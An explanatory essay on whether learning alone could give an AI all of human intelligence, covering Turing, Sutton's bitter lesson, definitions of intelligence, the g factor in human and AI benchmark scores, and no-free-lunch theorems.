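# Could an AI acquire all of human intelligence through learning alone?

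## The claim that learning is enough, and what it assumes

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers write a procedure that improves a program through examples or rewards, instead of writing the program's skills by hand. Systems built this way now hold conversations, write software and beat the best human players at chess and Go. Their success has reopened an old question in philosophy and psychology about how much of human intelligence comes from learning and how much has to be in place before learning can start. Some forecasters of advanced AI claim that a large enough general learner would pick up whatever people can do, so nobody needs to define intelligence or understand the brain first.

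The best-known recent version of this answer comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2021 he attacked a newspaper article by the economist Daron Acemoglu in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, and in the exchange with readers that followed he called the brains of humans, rats and insects blobs of learning ability. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) developed the idea, describing an animal's intelligence as a neural network (a mass of simple units whose connections change with experience) "arranged in a mildly clever way" that lets it learn efficiently. Larger networks with cleverer arrangements learn faster and more thoroughly. Alexander used this idea to explain why chimps are smarter than cows, why Einstein was smarter than most of us, and why the language model GPT-4 is more capable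 than its predecessor GPT-2. Experts had expected AI to need slow, separate work on abilities such as grammar and vision, but OpenAI, which made both models, got further by building a very large network and feeding it text.

The claim that learning alone yields all of human intelligence is stronger than what its best-known advocate wrote. He noted that migrating birds navigate by instinct. He also answered "Maybe not" to the question of whether a big enough network would surpass humans in every way, since humans do not surpass chimps in every way either.

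The facts about brains also fit a different explanation. *General Evolvable Brains*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a brain that holds a large stock of hard-wired tools and combines them as each task requires. Such a brain would use less of its volume as a task became familiar, and after an injury it would often find another combination of tools that worked. Human brains behave this way. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly once our ancestors had collected enough tools, or refined them enough, to copy one another reliably, and the later gains came from culture. Flexibility is therefore weak evidence for a single general learner, because a brain with many hard-wired tools would also appear flexible.

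### Turing's child machine and the bitter lesson

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had the idea before any machine could try it. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation, and he wanted a quicker way to make one than programming it directly. He guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate sixty people could finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded.

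Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. If the initial state has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", a programmer can write it fairly easily and education will supply the rest.

Turing left much of his proposal open. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would build one, try to teach it, alter it and try again, much as evolution alters hereditary material, but faster. Although he compared a child's mind to a notebook with many blank sheets, he thought opinions could differ on whether the machine should start out simple or with a complete system of logical inference built in. He also thought rewards and punishments could not be the whole of teaching. If a pupil has no other source of information, the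 amount he receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. The teacher therefore needs another way to convey information, such as language. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and that he had taught his own child machine a few things but the experiment had not really succeeded.

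Seventy years later there was a record to argue from. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found the same sequence of events again and again in the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. The program improves for a while and then stalls, and a rival with less built-in knowledge and far more computation overtakes it. He gave four cases:

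- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, this time with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks trained on huge data sets later beat the older statistical methods.
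- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated for anyone to write down and that researchers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Sutton's cases support a weaker claim than the slogan. By his own account, learning had no big role in the 1997 chess victory, so that case favours computation in general and provides little evidence about learning. His vision case involves networks that keep some built-in structure. He also chose prominent successes and didn't count the projects where a general method and more computation failed, so the essay doesn't show how often the lesson holds. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raised this worry when he reprinted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asking which problems search and learning keep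 winning on and what researchers should do about the rest.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the best-known image-labelling networks depend on convolution, a human design decision. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately that a cat in the corner is still a cat. The networks performed worse where designers had left something out. They lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light, and one of them mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks called it a sleight of hand to say that more training images would fix this, since people must still collect and label the images and design the network and the training regime. He added that a person may need only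 a handful of examples, while data sets at the time ran to billions, and that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20.

If Brooks was right on every count, human ingenuity has moved from describing the problem to designing the learner and its lessons. That matters a great deal for cost, but a well-designed learner might still acquire the ability in question. Much depends on whether engineers have to repeat this design work for each new ability. In 2019 Brooks thought that most problems needed their own network design. Alexander's favourite example suggests otherwise, because OpenAI applied one general approach to essays, music and pictures in turn. But each of those still needed its own large collection of human work to learn from.

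### What a learner consists of

The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* quotes the psychologist Mariam Aly, who defines learning as "a change in how the nervous system works as a function of experience". The same definition works for a machine if "the model" replaces "the nervous system". In both cases a learner has several parts, and the example of someone who moves house and has to bake bread in an unfamiliar oven illustrates all of them.

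Before she bakes her first loaf, the baker knows that heat browns a crust and that the colour of the kitchen walls makes no difference, and she has a nose. These are part of her prior, which is everything a learner brings to a task before any data arrive, including its architecture, assumptions and built-in knowledge. Some researchers call this inductive bias. Her experience is the run of loaves she bakes, each with its setting and result. Her update rule is how she changes her behaviour after each loaf, for instance by turning the dial down when the crust burns. Her feedback signal is the taste of the bread, and it depends on her goal. If she liked a black crust, she would learn something else from the same loaves. She can remember and compare only a limited number of loaves, and this limit corresponds to computing power in a machine.

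In most current AI systems the update rule is a form of gradient descent. The program measures its error, works out for each of its internal numbers (its weights) which direction of change would reduce that error, and moves each one a little that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose an oven bakes best at 200 degrees, the baker starts at 230, and the error is the square of the gap between the current setting and 200. At 230 the slope is 2 × 30 = 60. With a step size of 0.25, the next setting is 230 − 0.25 × 60 = 215 and the one after that is 207.5, so each loaf halves the gap. The same rule would tune any dial, but the decision to vary the temperature came from the prior. If the bread is bad because the yeast is stale, a baker who can change only the temperature will keep making bad bread, however many loaves she bakes.

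It is easy to confuse a learning procedure with what it produces. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has several competing definitions) separates them using the video game Pac-Man. One algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, while another edits the first so that it tends to play better over time. Learning capacity and acquired ability differ in a similar way. Learning capacity is how quickly, and over how wide a range of tasks, a system improves through experience. Acquired ability is what the system can do at a given moment, regardless of how it gained that ability. For example, a baker with ten years of experience may make better bread than a newcomer who learns twice as fast.

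Part of learning capacity is sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Learning fast and slow* (Meister, 2022) reports that animals learn to avoid a food after a single bout of intense nausea, and that mice in a labyrinth learn the shortest route to a reward after about ten rewards. That route takes 9 bits to specify, enough to pick out one possibility among 512. Turing's limit for ten rewards is about ten bits, so the mice come close to it, although they also learn from the walls and corners they meet on the way. The nausea result probably doesn't come from learning alone either. An animal that blames the food after one bad meal, rather than the weather or the lighting, must already be inclined to suspect food. High sample efficiency often indicates that the learner has a prior that suits the task.

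Three terms for learning in AI systems also need to be distinguished. Training is the phase in which developers run the update rule and the weights change. In-context learning is improvement within a single session, with the weights unchanged. For example, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and the model will play by them, but a new session starts without those rules. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use. A reader's comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* illustrates why continual learning matters. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out with more mathematics than they took in. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, likewise got better the longer it trained. The commenter saw no real equivalent in the language models of the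 time, whatever users did with the text inside a session. Software that saves a model's notes and shows them to it again later makes the distinction between in-context and continual learning somewhat less clear.

### What "learning alone" can mean

People who say that learning is enough may be making any of three claims.

- (a) The possibility claim: some learner, with a suitable prior and suitable experience, could acquire every human ability.
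- (b) The scaling claim: today's methods would do so if developers gave them enough computing power and data.
- (c) The capacity-alone claim: learning capacity suffices, whatever the prior and whatever the experience.

The possibility claim is hard to refute. Human children partly prove it, since they start with an inherited brain and develop the abilities of adults. The proof is only partial because no single person acquires every human ability; Einstein did not compose like Beethoven. But the claim becomes trivial if the prior may contain anything, because an engineer could then build in every human ability and call the result a learner. The claim is interesting when the prior is small compared with what the learner ends up with, and experiments on children and animals help to show how small it can be.

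A current AI system's failure at some task does not count against the possibility claim, but it does count against the scaling claim if it persists as models grow. Sutton himself appears to reject the scaling claim, at least for language models. According to the summary that his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, gives in *Richard Sutton*, language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough and continual learning will need a new architecture. This is less of a reversal than it sounds. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme that Sutton helped to write, proposes that agents learn from ordinary experience, without special training sets or human assistance, because methods that depend on them typically do not scale with computation. By that standard, a vast library of human writing looks a lot like human assistance. Sutton, who wrote the bitter lesson,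 seems to doubt that language models follow it, although Alexander took GPT-4 as a triumph of it.

Hardly anyone defends the capacity-alone claim when it is stated outright. Mathematicians have proved that every learner needs a prior, and the baker with stale yeast is a simple example of this problem. Turing expected to try many child machines before finding a good one, Sutton wants meta-methods built in, and Alexander's network needs a clever arrangement. People tend to assume the claim without stating it, when they conclude that a system will learn everything because it learns very well.

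The dispute between nativists and empiricists underlies all this. Nativists hold that people are born with knowledge or mental machinery for particular subjects, such as objects, numbers, other minds or grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of an inborn capacity for language is the best-known modern example. Empiricists hold that a few general learning mechanisms, together with rich experience, can produce our knowledge of all these subjects. Both sides accept that people have some innate abilities and learn some things from experience. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who compared the newborn mind to white paper, still credited people with natural powers to perceive, remember and compare, and a modern nativist agrees that children learn the words of their language from the people around them. They disagree about how much is innate and how specific it is to particular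 subjects. Sutton's advice to leave space, objects and symmetries out of the design puts him firmly with the empiricists, at least where machines are concerned.

The meaning of "learning alone" depends on whether evolution counts as learning. *Against evolution as an analogy* describes natural selection as an outer algorithm that edits the brain's algorithm over generations, much as the learning procedure edits the Pac-Man player. Anyone who counts that as learning can say that everything in the brain is learned, which leaves nothing to dispute. The argument is clearer if "learning" covers only what happens within one lifetime, or within one machine's training and use, and whatever evolution or an engineer supplied beforehand counts as prior.

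### From learning capacity to success in the world

Forecasters usually want to conclude that a good enough learner would match or outdo people in practice, which goes beyond a claim about learning. Their argument has roughly the following steps, and any of them can fail.

1. Brains get most of their abilities from general learning, and larger, better arranged brains have more learning capacity. This is wrong if specialised inherited tools do much of the work, or if humans stand out mainly because they copy one another so well.
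2. Engineers can build a machine with at least as much learning capacity as a person. Sample efficiency is the obvious weak point. If a machine needs a million examples where a person needs five, it will keep up only where a million examples exist.
3. Such a machine would acquire every ability that people have. It may lack the experience, since nobody has written down much of what a good nurse or negotiator knows, or it may lack feedback, since some projects take years to show whether they worked. "Every ability" is also difficult to check while researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence.
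4. The abilities hold up outside the conditions in which the machine acquired them. The network that misread the taped stop sign had presumably done well enough on ordinary signs.
5. Ability brings success. Money, allies, access to the physical world, time and luck all matter too, and how far more intelligent people and species actually succeed more is a question for evidence.

The argument depends least on its claim about brains. If brains turned out to be full of specialised tools, the argument would lose its best reason for expecting engineers to build a general learner, but they might build one anyway, and the later steps could still hold. A lack of suitable experience is a more serious problem, because a machine cannot use an ability it never acquired. Being widely used can partly make up for that lack, since a system that people find useful meets more situations and gets more feedback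 than it did in training. It benefits from them only if it can learn continually, or if its developers record what happened and retrain it.

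## What experts and test scores say intelligence is

To check whether a machine has acquired all of human intelligence, a researcher has to decide what that intelligence includes. Psychologists have worked on this by asking one another for definitions, and by giving people many different mental tests and looking for patterns in the scores. AI researchers have since borrowed both methods.

### A century of definitions

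In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published fourteen leading investigators' views on the nature of intelligence. Most of them equated it with one or more specific abilities, according to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO. Lewis Terman, who developed a famous American intelligence test, chose abstract thinking. Others chose the ability to learn or adapt, and some added non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, summarise these views differently and put learning and adapting to the environment first.

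Sternberg (1986) and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise with 24 experts in *What Is Intelligence?*, which includes a statistical comparison of the two symposia. Some of the chapter titles suggest that intelligence is hard to define. Lloyd Humphreys called his "Describing the Elephant", Earl Hunt called his "The Heffalump of Intelligence", after the creature that Winnie-the-Pooh never manages to catch, and Arthur Jensen put the word "Definition" in quotation marks. The symposia show a range of opinion, but with only 14 and 24 contributors, they are too small to show how common each opinion was.

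Humphreys (1994) defines intelligence as the whole stock of intellectual skills and knowledge that a person has acquired and can use at a given time, so a larger stock means more intelligence. He wanted to avoid the circularity of Edwin Boring's 1923 definition, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", which Sternberg and Kaufman call empty. He therefore let the consensus of experts decide which skills count as intellectual, although experts had disagreed in 1921 about what intelligence is.

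The largest collection, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), lists 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from people working on AI. Among the psychologists, Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "The capacity to acquire capacity", and Howard Gardner as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge one already has.

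In 2007, AI researchers mostly defined intelligence by what it achieves. Half of their 18 definitions mention goals, while none of the 18 dictionary and group definitions do. Some form of the word "learn" occurs in 12 of the dictionary and group definitions, but in only 2 of those from AI researchers.

Legg and Hutter followed them. They looked for recurring features in the list and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also put into mathematical form. They thought they didn't need to mention learning, because an agent could hardly succeed in many environments without it. That is plausible, but their definition makes success part of what intelligence is, so anyone who adopts it can't treat it as an open question whether more intelligent agents succeed more. The collection also leaves room for other definitions. Legg and Hutter picked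 out the common features by judgement, and a reader who started from the dictionary entries might have settled on learning.

### Able to learn a task, or able to do it

The same split between learning capacity and acquired ability runs through the newer argument about AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) places the best-known definitions along two axes. One runs from systems that can learn tasks to systems that can already do them. The other is the range of tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. François Chollet's definition belongs at the learning end because it concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. OpenAI's belongs at the doing end because it requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable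 work".

Goldfeder and colleagues reject nearly all the definitions they survey. They argue that a useful definition has to describe something feasible, be consistent, and let researchers measure progress. Definitions that cover every computable task describe something infeasible. Definitions modelled on people are inconsistent, because they call human intelligence "general" when it isn't. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him easily.

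Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, since the first claim is about what is possible in principle and the second is about what people can do in a lifetime. The dispute also matters less than it seems to here, because a machine could learn everything people can do without being able to solve every possible problem.

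Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, partly because learning has an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. But a tester still has to choose the tasks. A machine might pick up card games in minutes but never learn to calm a frightened patient, and its average speed would depend on how many card games the tester included. A definition based on learning therefore still needs a list of human abilities, although the list is less visible.

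A hypothetical system might be able to learn any subject as fast as a gifted student if given lessons and feedback, but have studied only bookkeeping and Portuguese so far. Whether it has all of human intelligence depends heavily on how intelligence is defined.

By Woodrow's definition, this system already has as much intelligence as the gifted student. The claim that a good enough general learner would have human intelligence then becomes nearly true by definition. If the system later failed to learn nursing or carpentry because it had no lessons, that would not refute the claim. But the system's intelligence was complete before its first lesson, so it did not acquire that intelligence through learning.

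By Humphreys's definition, the system has very little intelligence because it has few skills. It may acquire the rest, but that is a prediction about nursing, carpentry, diplomacy and thousands of other skills, and it could fail for any of them, for example because nobody has written the lessons. The system does not meet OpenAI's definition today. It could meet it later without learning to bring up a child, because that definition counts only paid work and parents aren't paid.

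A forecaster who concludes from a system's quick learning that it will acquire every human skill has switched from Woodrow's definition to Humphreys's halfway.

The same problem arises with real AI systems, because people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions considered, only the one based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on skill acquisition or on a human-style profile of mental abilities did not, and neither did one that grades systems by both the level and the breadth of their performance. The claim could not be judged under the economic definitions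 without evidence that AI had replaced human labour. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise only illustrates the point. The systems have also changed since then.

Experts still disagree. In answers dated November 2026, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar describes intelligence in terms of learning and adapting, while the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes many capacities, some of which conflict with each other. The imagined student would do well by Anandkumar's account, but by Gopnik's there may be no single amount of intelligence for it to have. For example, a child who presses every button on a new machine learns more about it than an adult who presses only the right one, but the adult gets the job done sooner, and it's hard to be very good at both at once. If human capacities conflict like this,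 a system with "all of human intelligence" would need to switch between them as people do over a lifetime, or as different people do in a society, and more learning capacity would not settle when it should switch.

### The g factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then and reports that the pattern recurs across sets of tests, populations and cultures. The g factor is the statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations. If abilities often conflicted, one might expect people who are good at one mental task to be worse at another.

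A small example shows how researchers extract it. Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and their scores correlate as in the table below, which uses invented numbers. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other.

| | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
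| Shape puzzles | | | 0.42 |

Assume that a single hidden quantity is responsible for all six correlations. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden quantity, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Call the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles a, b and c. From the table,

a × b = 0.72, a × c = 0.63, b × c = 0.56

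Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.81, so a = 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for shape puzzles. Digit memory has a correlation of 0.54 with vocabulary, so its loading is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6. The calculation has not used the last two entries in the digit-memory column, so they can check the result. The loadings predict 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and both match the table. Real tables never fit this neatly, so psychologists add further factors to explain the remaining correlation. The usual result is a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and accumulated knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

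Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that goes with the hidden quantity. For the four tests, the shares are 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent, an average of 57.5 percent. Another common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It would give about 67 percent for the same table, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable, which matters for the AI studies below. In human data, Krakauer reports, the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance.

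That leaves a lot unexplained. A contributor to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement* noticed that the best child in a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles. He wrote that the correlation never reaches 1.00, however the tester changes the task.

The g factor also can't serve as an inventory of human abilities, because it describes differences between people and so misses any ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree. For example, almost everyone can follow a conversation in a noisy room. If everyone got full marks on a test of this, the scores wouldn't correlate with those on any other test, even though the task might be very hard for a machine.

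Psychologists also disagree about why the correlations are positive. Spearman thought they came from a general mental energy, and Jensen thought they came from the speed or efficiency of nerve cells. Others identify g with a particular network in the brain. In all these explanations, one underlying thing helps with every test, and people differ in how much of it they have.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear in test scores even if no mental process is general. If a mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on 60 of them at random, two tests will share 36 processes on average, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Correlations like this across many tests produce a clear general factor. Process overlap theory, a more recent and related idea, holds that many tests draw on the same limited set of processes, such as keeping one's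 attention on the task.

The third kind of explanation concerns development. According to the mutualism theory of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), growth in one ability promotes growth in others, so abilities that started out unrelated become correlated. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary understands more of an arithmetic lesson, and a child who can reason about quantities learns more from a science book.

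All of these theories can produce the same table of correlations, so we can't use the table to tell which is right, but they have very different consequences for machines. If there is one common cause, an engineer who found its equivalent could improve every ability at once. If mutualism is right, generality is partly a result of learning. That supports the view that learning is enough, but only if the machine's skills help each other as a child's do. If Thomson was right, an engineer might have to supply a great many separate processes. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, a well-established regularity in scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that is supposed to cause it but has not been established.

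### Whether a fuzzy concept is enough

Alexander thinks it is a mistake to demand a sharp definition of intelligence. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* he describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations, using physical strength as his example. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and many other contests, and these results go together so reliably that one word covers them all. People still use the word even though there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at weightlifting.

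Alexander argues that intelligence works the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands. Alexander also accepts that one person's abilities can differ a good deal despite such correlations. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test, which can be seen as surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess or surprisingly low for the best player in the world.

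This account is attractive partly because evidence could overturn it. Alexander says it would be fair to drop the concept of strength if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength. The account is also good enough for many purposes. A forecaster can say that next year's model will be more intelligent than this year's, and readers will know roughly what to expect.

Treating intelligence as a bundle of correlated abilities supports comparisons between things that are far apart, such as a boxer and a grandmother. But the claim that a machine has acquired all of human intelligence covers every ability in the bundle, including those that correlate weakly with the rest, so assessing it requires a list of those abilities.

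Critics have also questioned whether the abilities that make up intelligence go together outside our species. Nearly all people have working eyes, a long-term memory, a language and a body they can control, and they differ mainly in how well these work, but machines may lack some of them altogether. A language model might get top marks in a written exam on the rules of football and be unable to play, while a robot that kicks a ball well may have no language, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is more intelligent.

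Alexander offers a partial answer by comparing animal species with each other and GPT models with each other. For example, GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT, so the correlation extends beyond people. Something fairly general might explain this, as computing power and training data do for language models. But the GPT models are closely related, which makes them an easy test.

### Common factors in the scores of AI models

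Researchers have tried to settle this by testing AI models as they would test people. They give the models benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and check whether models that do well on one also do well on the rest.

AI models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes the important caveat that this year's models beat those from several years ago at almost anything, so scores from models released over a long period will correlate strongly whatever the benchmarks measure. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged four to fourteen without adjusting for age, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because both increase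 as children grow up.

The number of factors a study finds depends a good deal on its design. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier attempts. One team tested 29 models and found three factors. The largest, comprehension, rose with model size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. Krakauer notes that they preferred to call it achievement because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades making sure their tests covered most aspects of human intelligence, and machines may need a different range of tests.

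With larger and newer samples, one factor usually dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The newest study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), is also the most careful about release dates. Zhu took 421 entries on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools. The main results use only the 96 entries that had scores on all twelve.

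Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance the benchmarks share. Models' scores on that factor closely tracked their release dates. After Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent, which is still sizeable. The fall is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a drop of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. The adjustment may also remove too much, since later models really are better.

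Zhu next tested whether the work-like benchmarks measure something separate. They did not form a factor of their own by the statistical rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu then tried to predict a model's score on each of these benchmarks from its scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. With linear methods, which predicted best, this improvement was small but too consistent to dismiss as chance. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted worse, the simple average did better than the three factors. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, and additional factors capture a little more.

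Krakauer sees signs of a bigger change, with AI becoming more specialised. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variance, or 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. On a set of four benchmarks, its share peaked at 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 percent for models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the 64 percent figure comes from four models, and he concedes that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The share could also have fallen because models released close together differ less from one another, and because there is little variation left to correlate once most models score near the maximum on a test. When he kept the older models in and added the new ones in order, the first component's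 share stayed above 90 percent.

He also subtracted the general component from the five benchmark scores and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. This mostly follows from the arithmetic, so it is little evidence that abilities conflict. When five tests count about equally towards the general component, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and five leftovers of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The few pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. So models probably have clusters of related skills below the general factor, as people do.

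The general factor looks weaker when the tests are more varied. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which includes benchmarks of vision and computer use, the first component captured only about half of the variance. Its share varies even more within single benchmarks. According to *BenchScope* (2026), the first component accounted for 50.5 percent of the variance on one programming benchmark and 16.5 percent on another. The smaller components change meaning as new families of models appear.

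None of these studies fully answers the rejoinder to Alexander. They test only language models, which share a basic design and learn from overlapping collections of text, much as people share a body plan and go to similar schools. Zhu left out the one benchmark that involved images because too few models had scores on it. The correlations confirm that "more intelligent" is a useful phrase for comparing language models, but they provide little evidence about whether it is useful for a self-driving car or for AlphaGo, the program that played Go better than any human and could do nothing else.

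The common factor also provides no score at which a model could do everything a person can. Epoch AI, for example, combines benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is useful for ranking models but has no such threshold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so ten points near the bottom need not represent the same gain as ten points near the top.

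Even among language models, a general factor could have two different causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the cause is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. If the cause is contingent, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at the same time. Researchers have long had the same dispute about g in people, but language models add a new possibility, because developers can design them to do well on a published list of tests.

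Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world, in which a model's strengths depend on what its developer trains it to do, in its second component, though that component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long, practical computer tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents without its models becoming equally strong in mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be strange if one underlying ability determined performance on every task.

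Both worlds allow a machine to acquire a very wide range of human abilities. In the contingent one, though, every gain requires its own data and training, and abilities that don't receive them will lag behind. Epoch AI suggests telling the two apart by testing models on something unusual that none of them has been trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual.

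## What mathematics says a learner can acquire

Test scores cover only the systems people have built and the tasks they have thought of, but mathematicians can prove things about every possible learner. Their proofs start from assumptions about what there is to learn, and the main disputes are about whether the real world fits those assumptions.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has to predict from the positions of three switches whether a lamp is on. If 1 means up and 0 means down, the switches have eight possible settings, from 000 to 111. A rule assigns "on" or "off" to each setting, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

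The learner has seen six settings. The lamp was off at 000, 001, 010 and 011, and on at 100 and 101. Each observation halves the number of rules that fit, so 256 / 2^6 = 4 rules remain. These four differ only at 110 and 111, the two settings the learner has not seen.

| Rule | Lamp at 110 | Lamp at 111 | Correct answers if the learner predicts "on, on" | Correct answers if it predicts "on, off" |
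|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | on | off | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | off | on | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | off | off | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

The other two pairs of predictions also average one correct answer out of two. At each unseen setting, two of the rules have the lamp on and two have it off, so either prediction is right under exactly two of the four rules. Analysing the six examples more cleverly can't help, because all four rules give the same answers for them. The same reasoning works for any number of switches. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a learner that had seen a million of them would still, on average, predict only half of the remaining 48,576 correctly. Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

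Most people would predict "on, on", because so far the lamp has copied the first switch. Both predictions would be wrong under rule 4, which also fits all six examples. People reject rule 4 because of a prior, their expectation that lamps follow simple rules.

The claim that capacity alone is enough is false. If all rules are equally likely, no learner does better than chance on cases it has not seen, and a learner that does better than chance under some rules must do worse under others.

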